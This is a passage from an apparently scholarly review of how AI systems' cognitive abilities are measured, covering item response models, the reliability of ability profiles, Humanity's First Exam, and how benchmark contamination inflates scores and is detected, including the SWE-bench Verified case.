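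One advantage over averaging is that test-takers don't need to answer the same items. Suppose two systems both get 60 percent right, one on easy items (*b* = −1) and the other on hard items (*b* = 1), with *a* = 1 throughout. Their averages are the same, but their estimated abilities are −0.6 and 1.4. The model also gives more weight to items that discriminate well and provides a standard error for each estimate.

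Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, built a model of this kind from 820 problems and 53 test configurations, most of them AI models at particular reasoning settings. Many problems allow partial credit, so they used a version for continuous scores, *y* = *a*(θ − *b*) + γ + ε, where *y* is the logarithm of the ratio of credit earned to credit missed, γ is the marker's leniency, and ε is random error. Five language models marked the answers, and γ corrects for differences of up to 8.2 percentage points in their average marks. The standard error of θ is σ/√(Σ*a*²), where σ is the typical size of the random error and the sum runs over the marked answers. An item with a discrimination of 2 therefore reduces the error as much as four items with a discrimination of 1.

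The item response model also changes how testers handle missing answers. In *GIM*, 2.3 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts at its highest reasoning setting came back empty or cut off. With those counted as wrong, its average fell below that of the same model at a lower setting. The item response model leaves the missing answers out, which puts the higher setting ahead. Patel and colleagues regard this as the correct order and attribute the failures to infrastructure. But the failures were concentrated on harder prompts at higher settings. If a model ran out of time on some of them because it could not find the solution, leaving those attempts out overstates its ability.

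Human baselines could benefit more, because an item response model can combine results from people who each took a different part of a long battery. Patel and colleagues gave each of their 246 participants 20 of the 820 problems and allowed them to use AI tools. Twenty problems give only a rough estimate of one person's ability, but a protocol like DeepMind's needs the distribution of abilities across the group.

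These benefits depend on the assumption that the same items are hard for everyone who takes the test. That is more plausible within a group of people, or a group of similar models, than when people and models share one scale. The formula also gives each test-taker only one ability score, so testers who want scores for ten faculties must fit it ten times or use a more complex statistical model.

*SkillEval* (2026) is an example of the latter. It uses a table, the Q-matrix, that lists the skills each question requires. A neural network uses this table and the models' scores to estimate each model's proficiency in each skill. One question can count towards several skills, which suits realistic tasks. However, errors in the table carry over into the profile. If a question about a chart is listed under reasoning alone, models that misread the chart will seem to reason badly.

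Even a well-fitted statistical model describes a system only at particular settings. The 95 percent ranges for θ in *GIM* are narrow, about 0.05 logits (the natural unit of θ in the formula) either way for most models. Within several model families, θ differs by 0.6 to 0.9 logits between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. On an item with a discrimination of 1, that difference would raise a 50 percent score to between 65 and 71 percent. A profile that names the model but not the setting can therefore leave out a difference more than ten times its margin of error.

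### One verdict from ten faculties

People who read a profile often want a single verdict, such as whether the system has reached human level. The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues is the sum of ten component scores, so strengths offset weaknesses. A system with full marks on nine components and zero on the tenth would score 90 percent. The alternative is to require a pass on every faculty, so that a system that fails one fails overall.

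Burnell and colleagues interpret profiles in the second way, though they don't propose an official pass mark. They expect a system that is below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten has shown that it can match at least half of the human sample. This approach is reasonable because skill at mathematics doesn't help a system that has forgotten what the customer asked for. A sum makes more sense when the user can choose tasks that avoid the weakness.

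Noise affects the two rules very differently. Suppose a system is truly better than the median person on every faculty, by one standard error each time (a little over four points with 100 items per faculty). It has an 84 percent chance of scoring above the median on any one faculty. If the errors are independent, its chance of doing so on all ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 percent, so it will usually fail when it should pass. The average of the ten scores has a standard error about three times smaller than that of each score, so the same system's average would be above the human median more than 99 percent of the time.

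Lengthening the tests to 400 items per faculty raises the system's chance of passing all ten to about 79 percent. The errors may not be independent, however, because a confusing instruction that appears throughout the battery would lower all ten scores together. With 100 items per faculty, the chance of passing all ten therefore lies between 17 percent, if the errors are independent, and 84 percent, if they are perfectly correlated.

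Most people would also fail this rule. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of .5, one in eleven would be. A person who is above the median on all ten is therefore unusually capable, even though half of all people are above the median on any one.

Burnell and colleagues set the top of the scale at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They consider a stronger test, matching or beating the best person in the sample each time, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum depends on one person and tends to rise as testers recruit more people.

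### Why the shape is less reliable than the scores

If a system's true score is 80 on all ten faculties, and the human mean and standard deviation are the same as before, its true profile is a flat line at the 84th percentile. With 100 items per faculty, its best and worst observed scores will typically be about 12 points apart, at roughly 86 and 74. The published profile would run from about the 65th percentile to the 95th, and a reader would see a strength and a weakness that the system does not have.

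Psychologists express the problem as the reliability of a difference. For two scores *x* and *y* with the same spread, it is:

r(difference) = ((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two scores, and r_xy is the correlation between them. If both reliabilities are .9 and the correlation is .8, the reliability of the difference is (.9 − .8)/(1 − .8) = .5. Measurement error accounts for a tenth of the variance in each score but half of the variance in the difference, because subtraction removes what the two scores have in common and keeps the errors of both. If the correlation were .3, the reliability of the difference would be .86.

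Profiles are therefore most trustworthy when the faculties are only weakly correlated. People's abilities correlate, which makes their profiles less trustworthy. The same is probably true of AI models, since models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others.

For a single system, it is simpler to calculate the standard error of the gap between two scores. Suppose a system scores 80 on memory and 72 on attention, with 100 items each and the same human distribution for both. These scores are at the 84th and 58th percentiles, so attention looks like a clear weakness. The standard errors are 4 and 4.5 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(4² + 4.5²), or about 6 points. If the two true scores were equal, a gap of 8 points or more would still appear in nearly one comparison out of five. Ten faculties allow 45 such comparisons, so we should expect a few false gaps.

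A total score needs fewer tasks than a profile. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* found no large gains from using 14 IDS-2 subtests instead of 7 to measure general ability. A profile needs enough tasks for each ability, because memory items add little to the precision of an attention score.

Results for AI models partly bear this out. When Patel and colleagues calculated abilities separately for each category of problem in *GIM*, most were within a few tenths of a logit of the model's overall ability, and the overall ranking held in most categories. They attribute this to their problems, each meant to combine several kinds of reasoning, and warn against treating the category scores as separate skills. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used factor analysis to extract eight skills from models' scores on many tasks, and found that they stayed much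 the same when the set of models or tasks changed. This is useful evidence about the dimensions of a profile, but not about how precisely any one model's position on them is known.

### The dispute over subtest profiles

From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, psychologists developed many ways of interpreting profiles, or patterns of subtest scores, mostly from the Wechsler scales. They hoped to identify children with learning difficulties and choose the right help for them. Studies found that the profiles identified these children with limited accuracy.

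*PASS Theory of Intelligence and Its Measurement Using the Cognitive Assessment System* describes a dispute over whether to interpret anything beyond the total score. Alan Kaufman, a leading authority on the Wechsler scales, advocated interpreting scores at many levels, from the total down to the subtests. His critics reply that a score should be interpreted only if it measures its construct precisely and adds something that other scores don't. In their analyses of several major batteries, the total was the most valid score, and they advise practitioners to report only that. A reanalysis of the studies behind Carroll's three-layer theory similarly concluded that nearly all of Carroll's specific abilities "have little-to-no interpretive relevance above and beyond that of general intelligence".

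A more recent study, *Understanding Cognitive Heterogeneity in Children Referred to Mental Health Services*, looked directly for types of profile in ten Wechsler subtests, using a large archive of children referred to child psychiatrists in Turkey. A general factor accounted for 76.7 percent of the variation that the subtests shared. With each child's overall level removed, the remaining patterns did not fall into clearly separate groups. This counts against sorting children into profile types, though a child can have a real strength or weakness without belonging to a type.

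Schneider and Kaufman (2016) defend the broader approach in *Let's Not Do Away with Comprehensive Cognitive Assessments Just Yet*, arguing on logical and empirical grounds that comprehensive testing provides useful information for evaluating and treating learning disabilities. Profiles have a strong intuitive appeal, since a child with an average IQ who reasons well but has very poor working memory seems to need different help from a child who is average at everything. Critics can accept this example and still doubt that subtest scores identify such children reliably or lead to better treatment. In *Why Questionable Assessment Practices Remain Popular in School Psychology*, Farmer, McGill and colleagues (2021) cite surveys in which many school psychologists still used profile analysis despite the negative research.

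The critics seem to have the stronger argument about small differences between a child's subtest scores, but their conclusions don't transfer directly to AI systems. An AI system's scores can differ far more. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, a gap that noise couldn't plausibly explain. Testers can also give a system thousands of items, while a child tires after an hour or two. The criticism still applies almost unchanged to differences of a few points between two leading models.

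### Humanity's First Exam

Testers can also change the shape of a profile by scoring the same answers with a different metric. An example is *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of simple questions that Google released in November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three close variants, for instance with different objects or a different layout. The models answered every prompt repeatedly.

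The single-try score is the share of answers that are right on one attempt. The all-correct score is the share of families in which the model gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models had single-try scores of 96 to 98 percent. Their all-correct scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent and averaged 85.8 percent. The weakest of the 18 models had an all-correct score of 18.6 percent.

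How far the all-correct score falls below the single-try score depends on how the errors are distributed. A model that gets 2 percent of answers wrong has a single-try score of 98 percent. If its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all 16 answers in a family right is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72 percent. If it instead always fails the same 2 percent of prompts, scattered at random over the families, it gets a family right whenever none of the family's four prompts is among them, which has a probability of 0.98⁴, or about 92 percent.

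This difference can even reverse a profile, as in an invented model that handles text and images differently.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 98% | 97% |
| Where the errors fall | At random over all answers | Always on the same 3% of prompts |
| Families fully right | 72% | 89% |

Text is the stronger area on the first measure but much weaker on the second. The first row of percentages is more useful to someone who asks a question once, and the last row to someone who automates thousands of similar questions.

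The errors of real models seem closer to the second pattern. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent all-correct. Its all-correct score would have been about 70 percent if its errors were independent, and about 91 percent if they were fixed to particular prompts. So nearly all of Astra's errors probably fell in about one family in thirteen, where it got roughly three answers in ten wrong. The errors weren't completely fixed, because the top five models solved every family on a measure that allows for failed attempts.

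Whether errors are independent or clustered affects what the exam implies for practical work. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates compound when an AI agent has to complete many steps. If each step had an independent 2 percent chance of error, a 35-step task would fail about half the time. With clustered errors, most such tasks would succeed and a few would fail repeatedly, which is easier to manage if the user can identify them.

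Kelly and colleagues also report that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, although by Rojas's figures only 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58 percent, include an image. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31 percent of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, so more reasoning changes the shape of a profile as well as its height. The visual gains were probably smaller because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

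Rojas describes how the error bars are calculated, using a bootstrap that resamples whole families 10,000 times. Each time, a computer draws 136 families at random from the original 136, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on the particular families in the exam. Drawing whole families is the right choice because a model that fails one variant is likely to fail the others in its family, so 544 prompts carry less information than 544 unrelated questions would. For a score of 92.4 percent, a rough calculation gives a margin of about 4.5 points either way. Finer breakdowns are much less certain, since causal reasoning has only two families and structural analogy, one of the 23 categories in the original plan, has none.

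The scores are also a poor guide to how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If a model never gets half of all simple questions wrong and gets the other half wrong 4 percent of the time, its error rate is 2 percent overall but 4 percent on an exam that keeps only the second half. The selection probably affects the breakdown by ability as well, since it removed any kind of question that all five models had mastered.

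The human scores have the opposite bias. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had answered each seed question correctly, so the exam excludes questions that people often get wrong. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the best models' single-attempt scores.

The choice of the five models may also affect the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, the filter would have kept more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's newer models than for OpenAI's. OpenAI's models took the first two places on single-try accuracy, and without results on unfiltered questions it's hard to tell how much the filter contributed to that.

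## Contamination: how exposure changes a score and how it is detected

The calculations so far assumed that each question is new to the system. A language model's training data may already include the question, because it covers much of the public internet, where people post test questions and answers and argue about the answers at length.

### Kinds of exposure

In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The test-taker has to give the price of the ball. Many people say 10 pence, but the answer is 5 pence. A model could have come across this puzzle in at least five ways.

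| Kind of exposure | What the training data contains |
|---|---|
| Item with its answer | The puzzle, followed by "5 pence" |
| Item alone | The puzzle in a quiz without an answer key |
| Paraphrase or translation | The same puzzle about a scarf and a hat, or in Spanish |
| Worked discussion | An article on why people say 10 pence |
| Practice on the same type of task | Thousands of other puzzles with a tempting wrong answer |

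Everyone agrees that training data is contaminated if it contains a test item and its answer, as a worked discussion of the item usually does. The item alone reveals less, but it usually counts as contamination too, because a developer or another model can supply the answer later.

Writers disagree more about paraphrases. Developers mostly filter their training data by looking for matching strings of text, so in practice they treat only near-verbatim copies as contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) also counts "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that teach a model enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 AI benchmarks, uses a broader definition still, which includes memorised partial answers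 and closely related information. It also argues that a popular benchmark becomes effectively contaminated when developers keep choosing methods that do well on it.

Practice on the same type of task is the hardest case. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may want to include every common task in the training data. That seems fair for multiplication, since a pupil who has practised 10,000 problems and can now solve new ones has learned to multiply. The go/no-go task is different because testers use it only as a sign of inhibitory control in other situations. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard for coaching, heavy practice on the go/no-go format is a problem even if every test item is new, unless it also improves inhibitory control in those other situations.

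### What exposure adds to a score

Let *p* be a model's accuracy on items it has not seen, *m* its accuracy on exposed items, and *c* the share of the test's items that are exposed. Then:

observed score = *p* + *c*(*m* − *p*)

If *p* is 0.60, *m* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.3, the observed score is 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.705, which is 10.5 percentage points higher than the model would score on new problems. Testers usually know only the observed score, which would be the same for a model with no exposure and a *p* of 0.705, or for one with half the test exposed and a *p* of 0.46.

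Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured *p* and *m* directly in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They trained small models from scratch and inserted questions and answers from seven benchmarks into the training data. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49 percent of the questions it had not seen, 65 percent of those it had seen four times, 81 percent of those it had seen twelve times and 96 percent of those it had seen 144 times. So *m* depends heavily on repetition, and a single stray copy of a test is much less serious than many copies.

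Exposure changes the shape of a profile even when it is equal across faculties. The formula can be rewritten as (1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*, so exposure of 30 percent shrinks every gap between faculties to 70 percent of its true size. If a model's real scores are 85 on one faculty and 40 on another, and *m* is 95, it will score 88 and 56.5. The gap falls from 45 points to 31.5, so the model's weakness is still visible but looks much milder than it is.

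Unequal exposure can make a profile show strengths and weaknesses that the system doesn't have. Suppose a system's true score is 60 on every faculty and *m* is 95. As before, the human mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 10.

| Faculty | Share of items exposed | Observed score | Apparent percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cognition | 60% | 81 | 86th |
| Reasoning | 30% | 70.5 | 52nd |
| Attention | 10% | 63.5 | 26th |
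| Learning | 0% | 60 | 16th |

A reader would conclude that the system is socially gifted and learns poorly, when it is at the 16th percentile on everything. Longer tests would not reduce this error.

Real exposure is at least this uneven. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering a 1 percent sample of the initial training text and everything used in the later stages. They found no duplicates of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, but they found verbatim copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. They also found semantic duplicates for 76 percent of the problems in a set from the programming competition site CodeForces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. A profile of Olmo 3 built from these four tests would partly reflect which kinds of problems people post online.

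### Why classic psychology tests are especially exposed

Many of the best-known tasks in cognitive psychology have a handful of famous items. The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check an answer that comes to mind too easily. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule. False-belief stories test theory of mind, and in matrix puzzles, people identify the missing figure in a grid. These items have appeared for decades in textbooks, lecture notes, popular books and on quiz sites, usually with the correct answer and an explanation of the common mistake. This is the kind of repetition that raised *m* in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues.

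Overexposure also affects tests given to people. Someone who remembers the ball puzzle, a classic reflection item, can answer it without overriding an intuition. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) argues that the success of the classic items has made them too familiar, which weakens the claim that they measure whether people override their intuitions.

Models can also learn how psychological tests are scored. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall items, apply the scoring schemes and adjust their answers to reach a target score. The study did not cover ability tests, but these appear in the same textbooks and so may be contaminated too.

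Other classic tasks are much less vulnerable to contamination. A digit-span test can use a new random string of digits every time, and knowing the task exists doesn't help anyone repeat the string. Contamination is therefore likely to inflate scores on the reasoning and social parts of a battery more than on the parts that test memory or attention.

### Altered items and the transparent container

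One way to test whether a model relies on a published item is to change the item so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say what she loves eating, and the right answer is jam, because Anna believes the label. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman made the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so the answer should be ice cream, but GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly chose jam.

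Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. GPT-4 had solved about 90 percent of the original stories in an earlier study. Pi and colleagues took 14 stories with transparent containers, asked each model about every story 20 times, and then added small clarifications.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
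| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

If GPT-4 had only been matching the story to the published version, it should have kept answering "jam" after the extra sentence. Instead, it did about as well as on the original stories once the text made clear that she recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that models often fail because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. This is good evidence that a low score on altered items does not by itself prove memorisation. But the added sentence nearly states the answer, so GPT-4 may still have relied on the familiar story when the text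 was less explicit.

A similar dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters, such as "abcd is to abce as ijkl is to what?" For *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet and gave the problems to 263 people and three GPT models. On simple problems people still did well, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell also altered matrix puzzles made of digits. Moving the blank away from its usual bottom-right corner lowered the models' accuracy but not people's. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to either, which is hard to explain if the models only remembered digit patterns.

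Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had replied to earlier versions of the alphabet experiment. They argued that a scrambled alphabet requires the solver to count positions in a list, which language models did badly at the time. GPT-4 performed about as well as people when they let it write and run code, which it used to find those positions. Counting may not explain everything, because Lewis and Mitchell's models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet when asked directly. Still, the reply shows that altering an item can add a new difficulty as well as remove a familiar answer.

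When a model scores lower on altered problems, its wrong answers are often more informative than the size of the drop. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), researchers changed reflection problems about people working together so that the people walked together instead, and the number of people no longer mattered. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62 to 22 percent. Across all the models, 52.8 percent of the wrong answers to the altered problems used the method that solves the original. Extra difficulty alone would not produce that mistake so often.

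Models from 2025 do considerably better. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new questions based on Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had trained on the published ones. Out of 14 points, Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without, GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 9 each. About four-fifths of the points the reasoning models lost were on two of the seven types of alteration. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu would presumably see the flower on returning, but Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and called the story a classic false-belief task.

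De Haan and colleagues think these questions are hard because they require the reader to picture the scene. Memory of the published test would explain Claude's remark at least as well. The experiment has only two questions per type, which is too few to distinguish the two explanations, and it didn't test the models of late 2026.

### Searching for matching text

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test. Developers typically look for long runs of shared text, such as 13 consecutive words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The search takes little compute and reliably finds verbatim copies, provided that someone runs it on all the data. Olmo 3's developers had a filter, but the copies of ZebraLogic still ended up in one of their later training sets, an error they have since fixed.

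Text matching misses almost all paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the semantic duplicates they found, and no single filter caught more than 6.5 percent. Together, the filters caught 11 percent of the duplicates of CodeForces problems and under 1 percent of the duplicates of MBPP problems.

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, but outsiders can search the web for test questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8 percent of them. The rate was 18 percent in science and mathematics and 10 percent in the humanities. But a question can be online without being in a model's training data, and the sample had only nine questions per subject, so the 67 percent reported for philosophy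 represents six questions.

### Asking the model to complete an item

Testers can also show a model part of an item and ask for the rest. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each question and asked six models to supply it. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14 percent of the time. An exact match suggests that the model has seen the question before, although some options, such as a missing number in a series, are easy to guess.

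Reddy M and Karmakar also hid one word of the question, which the models restored 47 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because language models are trained to guess words from context. The headline figure, that 72.5 percent of questions show signs of memorisation, combines both tests and is probably much too high. In another part of the study, DeepSeek R1 answered only 29 percent of the original questions correctly, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A fault in the set-up seems a more likely explanation than the special kind of memorisation they propose.

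Completion tests also miss a lot of contamination. A model can learn how to solve an item from seeing it in training without being able to reproduce its wording. A developer could also train a model to refuse requests to complete test items.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

A third method uses the order in which a test's items were published. A language model assigns a probability, or likelihood, to any text. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher likelihood than any other. The tester computes the likelihood of the items in their published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most likely of the 100.

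This method has the advantage of not depending on how hard or guessable the items are. However, the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The method can detect exposure to a whole file but not to single items, so it would miss a puzzle that appears on a thousand web pages among different items. It also fails if the items were published in a meaningful order, such as from easiest to hardest.

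Other detectors that rely on likelihoods can stop working after further training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced one such detector's accuracy from very high to little better than guessing, while the contaminated model's scores kept rising.

### Writing a parallel test

The fourth method is to write new items that match the old ones and compare the scores. The best-known example is GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used it to test whether models had memorised GSM8K, a public set of primary-school word problems from 2021. The researchers had people write new problems without help from language models, matched them to GSM8K on number of steps and size of answers, and kept 1,205 of the original 2,108.

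They then checked that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. Fourteen people given 15 minutes per set solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also scored about the same on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower fairly consistently. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems.

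The leading models may have seen GSM8K even though they show no gap. The inflation in the formula is *c*(*m* − *p*), which disappears as *p* approaches *m*, however large *c* is. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to clean the training data for that model alone. A parallel test therefore measures how much exposure inflated the score, which is usually what a tester wants to know, but not how much exposure there was.

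The comparison also needs many items. With 1,200 problems in each set and a score of 80 percent, the gap has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is clearly not due to chance. With 100 items per set, a plausible size for one faculty in a battery, the standard error is 5.7 points, and a tester could easily miss an inflation of five points. If training on the format raises a model's scores on old and new items equally, the gap stays at zero.

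### Paraphrases can raise scores on items the model never saw

Spiesberger and colleagues tested that last possibility. They split MuSR in half, trained Olmo 3 on paraphrased versions of one half, and tested it on both. Its score rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on both halves, but stayed the same on another set of mystery stories. A tester who compared exposed items with unexposed ones would have found no difference and concluded that the result was not contaminated.

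In the formula's terms, exposure to some items had raised *p* for the rest of the test, but apparently not for other tests of the same ability. However, the other set of stories was a poor control, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before and after. The effect also varied, since paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, while paraphrases of MBPP exercises raised the score on a different programming test from 55 to 67 percent, which looks like real learning.

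In a more realistic experiment, they mixed four paraphrases of each exposed MuSR item into 10,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unexposed half of the items than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap appeared because the clean model got worse as training went on. The rate of four in 10,000 is an estimate for MBPP, whose exercises include everyday tasks such as flattening a list. Cognitive tasks may have far fewer close variants in ordinary text, unless they are famous. The result is still worrying for a battery, because keeping some items secret does not fully protect a test when paraphrases of the others are in circulation.

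### How much a model forgets

Bordt and colleagues found that a model may forget a test it saw early in training, depending on how much other text follows. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. When they trained a small model on twice that amount, twelve copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At fifteen times that amount, they could no longer detect the effect. Many recent models are trained on more than ten times the rule-of-thumb amount.

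They confirmed the pattern on OLMo-7B, a larger model. Four copies of the test questions raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found substantial forgetting, although a significant effect remained for questions with 144 copies. Its authors suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty.

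These results are reassuring about a single leaked file, but less so about classic test items such as the bat-and-ball puzzle, which recurs throughout almost any large collection of web text. Bordt and colleagues found that models best retain examples that recur throughout training, even better than those from near the end.

Forgetting may also be less complete than it appears. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions near the start of an extended training run. By the end, the contaminated models' advantage over clean ones had shrunk to almost nothing. Both groups then received the same further training, with no test questions in it. In nearly every case the contaminated models then scored more than 2 points higher, and in one case 4 points higher. A gap of 2 points is close to the margin of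 error for a single model, so the evidence is the consistency of the gap across models. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

The type of further training mattered too. After training on worked examples, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar tests that had not leaked, so some of the gain was real. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that training on worked examples made lightly contaminated models better at predicting the text of the test but made heavily contaminated ones worse at it. An audit halfway through training can therefore mislead, so developers should check the finished model.

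### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most prominent AI benchmarks, partly because of exposure. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model has to write a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark.

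First, many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore flawed, so a capable model with no inside knowledge would probably have stopped improving at around 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent.

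The other reason is that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns, with varying hints, to test what they could recall. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than the task's identification number.

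The two problems made each other worse. Some hidden tests required a particular name that the problem statement never mentioned, so a model that remembered the project's history could pass tests that a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them included when the project had introduced the required parameter. In such cases *p* is near zero for everyone, and nearly all of the score comes from exposure.

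OpenAI showed that exposure had occurred but did not estimate how many points it added to scores, which would have required something like a parallel test. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. It later withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

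## What "held out" can mean when the training data is vast

SWE-bench Verified used public problems, which models were almost certain to see in training. Burnell and colleagues propose avoiding this with held-out tasks, but "held out" can mean very different things. One tester might withhold 500 puzzles of a kind the system has practised millions of times, while another might invent an entirely new kind of puzzle. Both could call their puzzles held out, but a high score on the first set may owe far more to practice.

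### Four degrees of novelty

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead.

The proposal also considers what the developer knew. A chess program can play well from a position it has never encountered, but its developers knew it would play chess and prepared it for that. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) summarises the wider scheme. Local generalisation covers new examples within a known domain, broad generalisation covers situations the system's creator could not have foreseen, and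 extreme generalisation covers unknown tasks in unknown domains.

A test battery needs finer divisions at the lower end. The table applies four degrees of novelty to a three-by-three matrix puzzle.

| What is new | How it would look for a matrix puzzle |
|---|---|
| Items from a known generator | The system has practised on a million grids from a program that varies shape, size and number. The test uses the same program with new random settings. |
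| Items of a known task type | A psychologist draws grids with rules that the program lacks, such as a third figure made from the overlap of the other two. |
| The task type, for the system only | The training data contains no matrix puzzles, but the developer knows they are coming and builds in a way to compare rows and columns. |
| The task type, for system and developer | The developer finished the system before anyone had thought of matrix puzzles. |

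New items from a known generator can contain the same shortcut as the old ones. For example, RAVEN is a 2019 data set of 70,000 computer-generated matrix puzzles. Its generator made the wrong options by changing one feature of the right answer at a time, so the right answer was usually the option that had most in common with the others. Researchers found that neural networks could often pick it without being given the grid. Testing on new puzzles from the same program would not have exposed this flaw, because they would have shared it. Generators now exist for many kinds of puzzle, including *ARC-GEN* (2025) for Chollet's grid puzzles.

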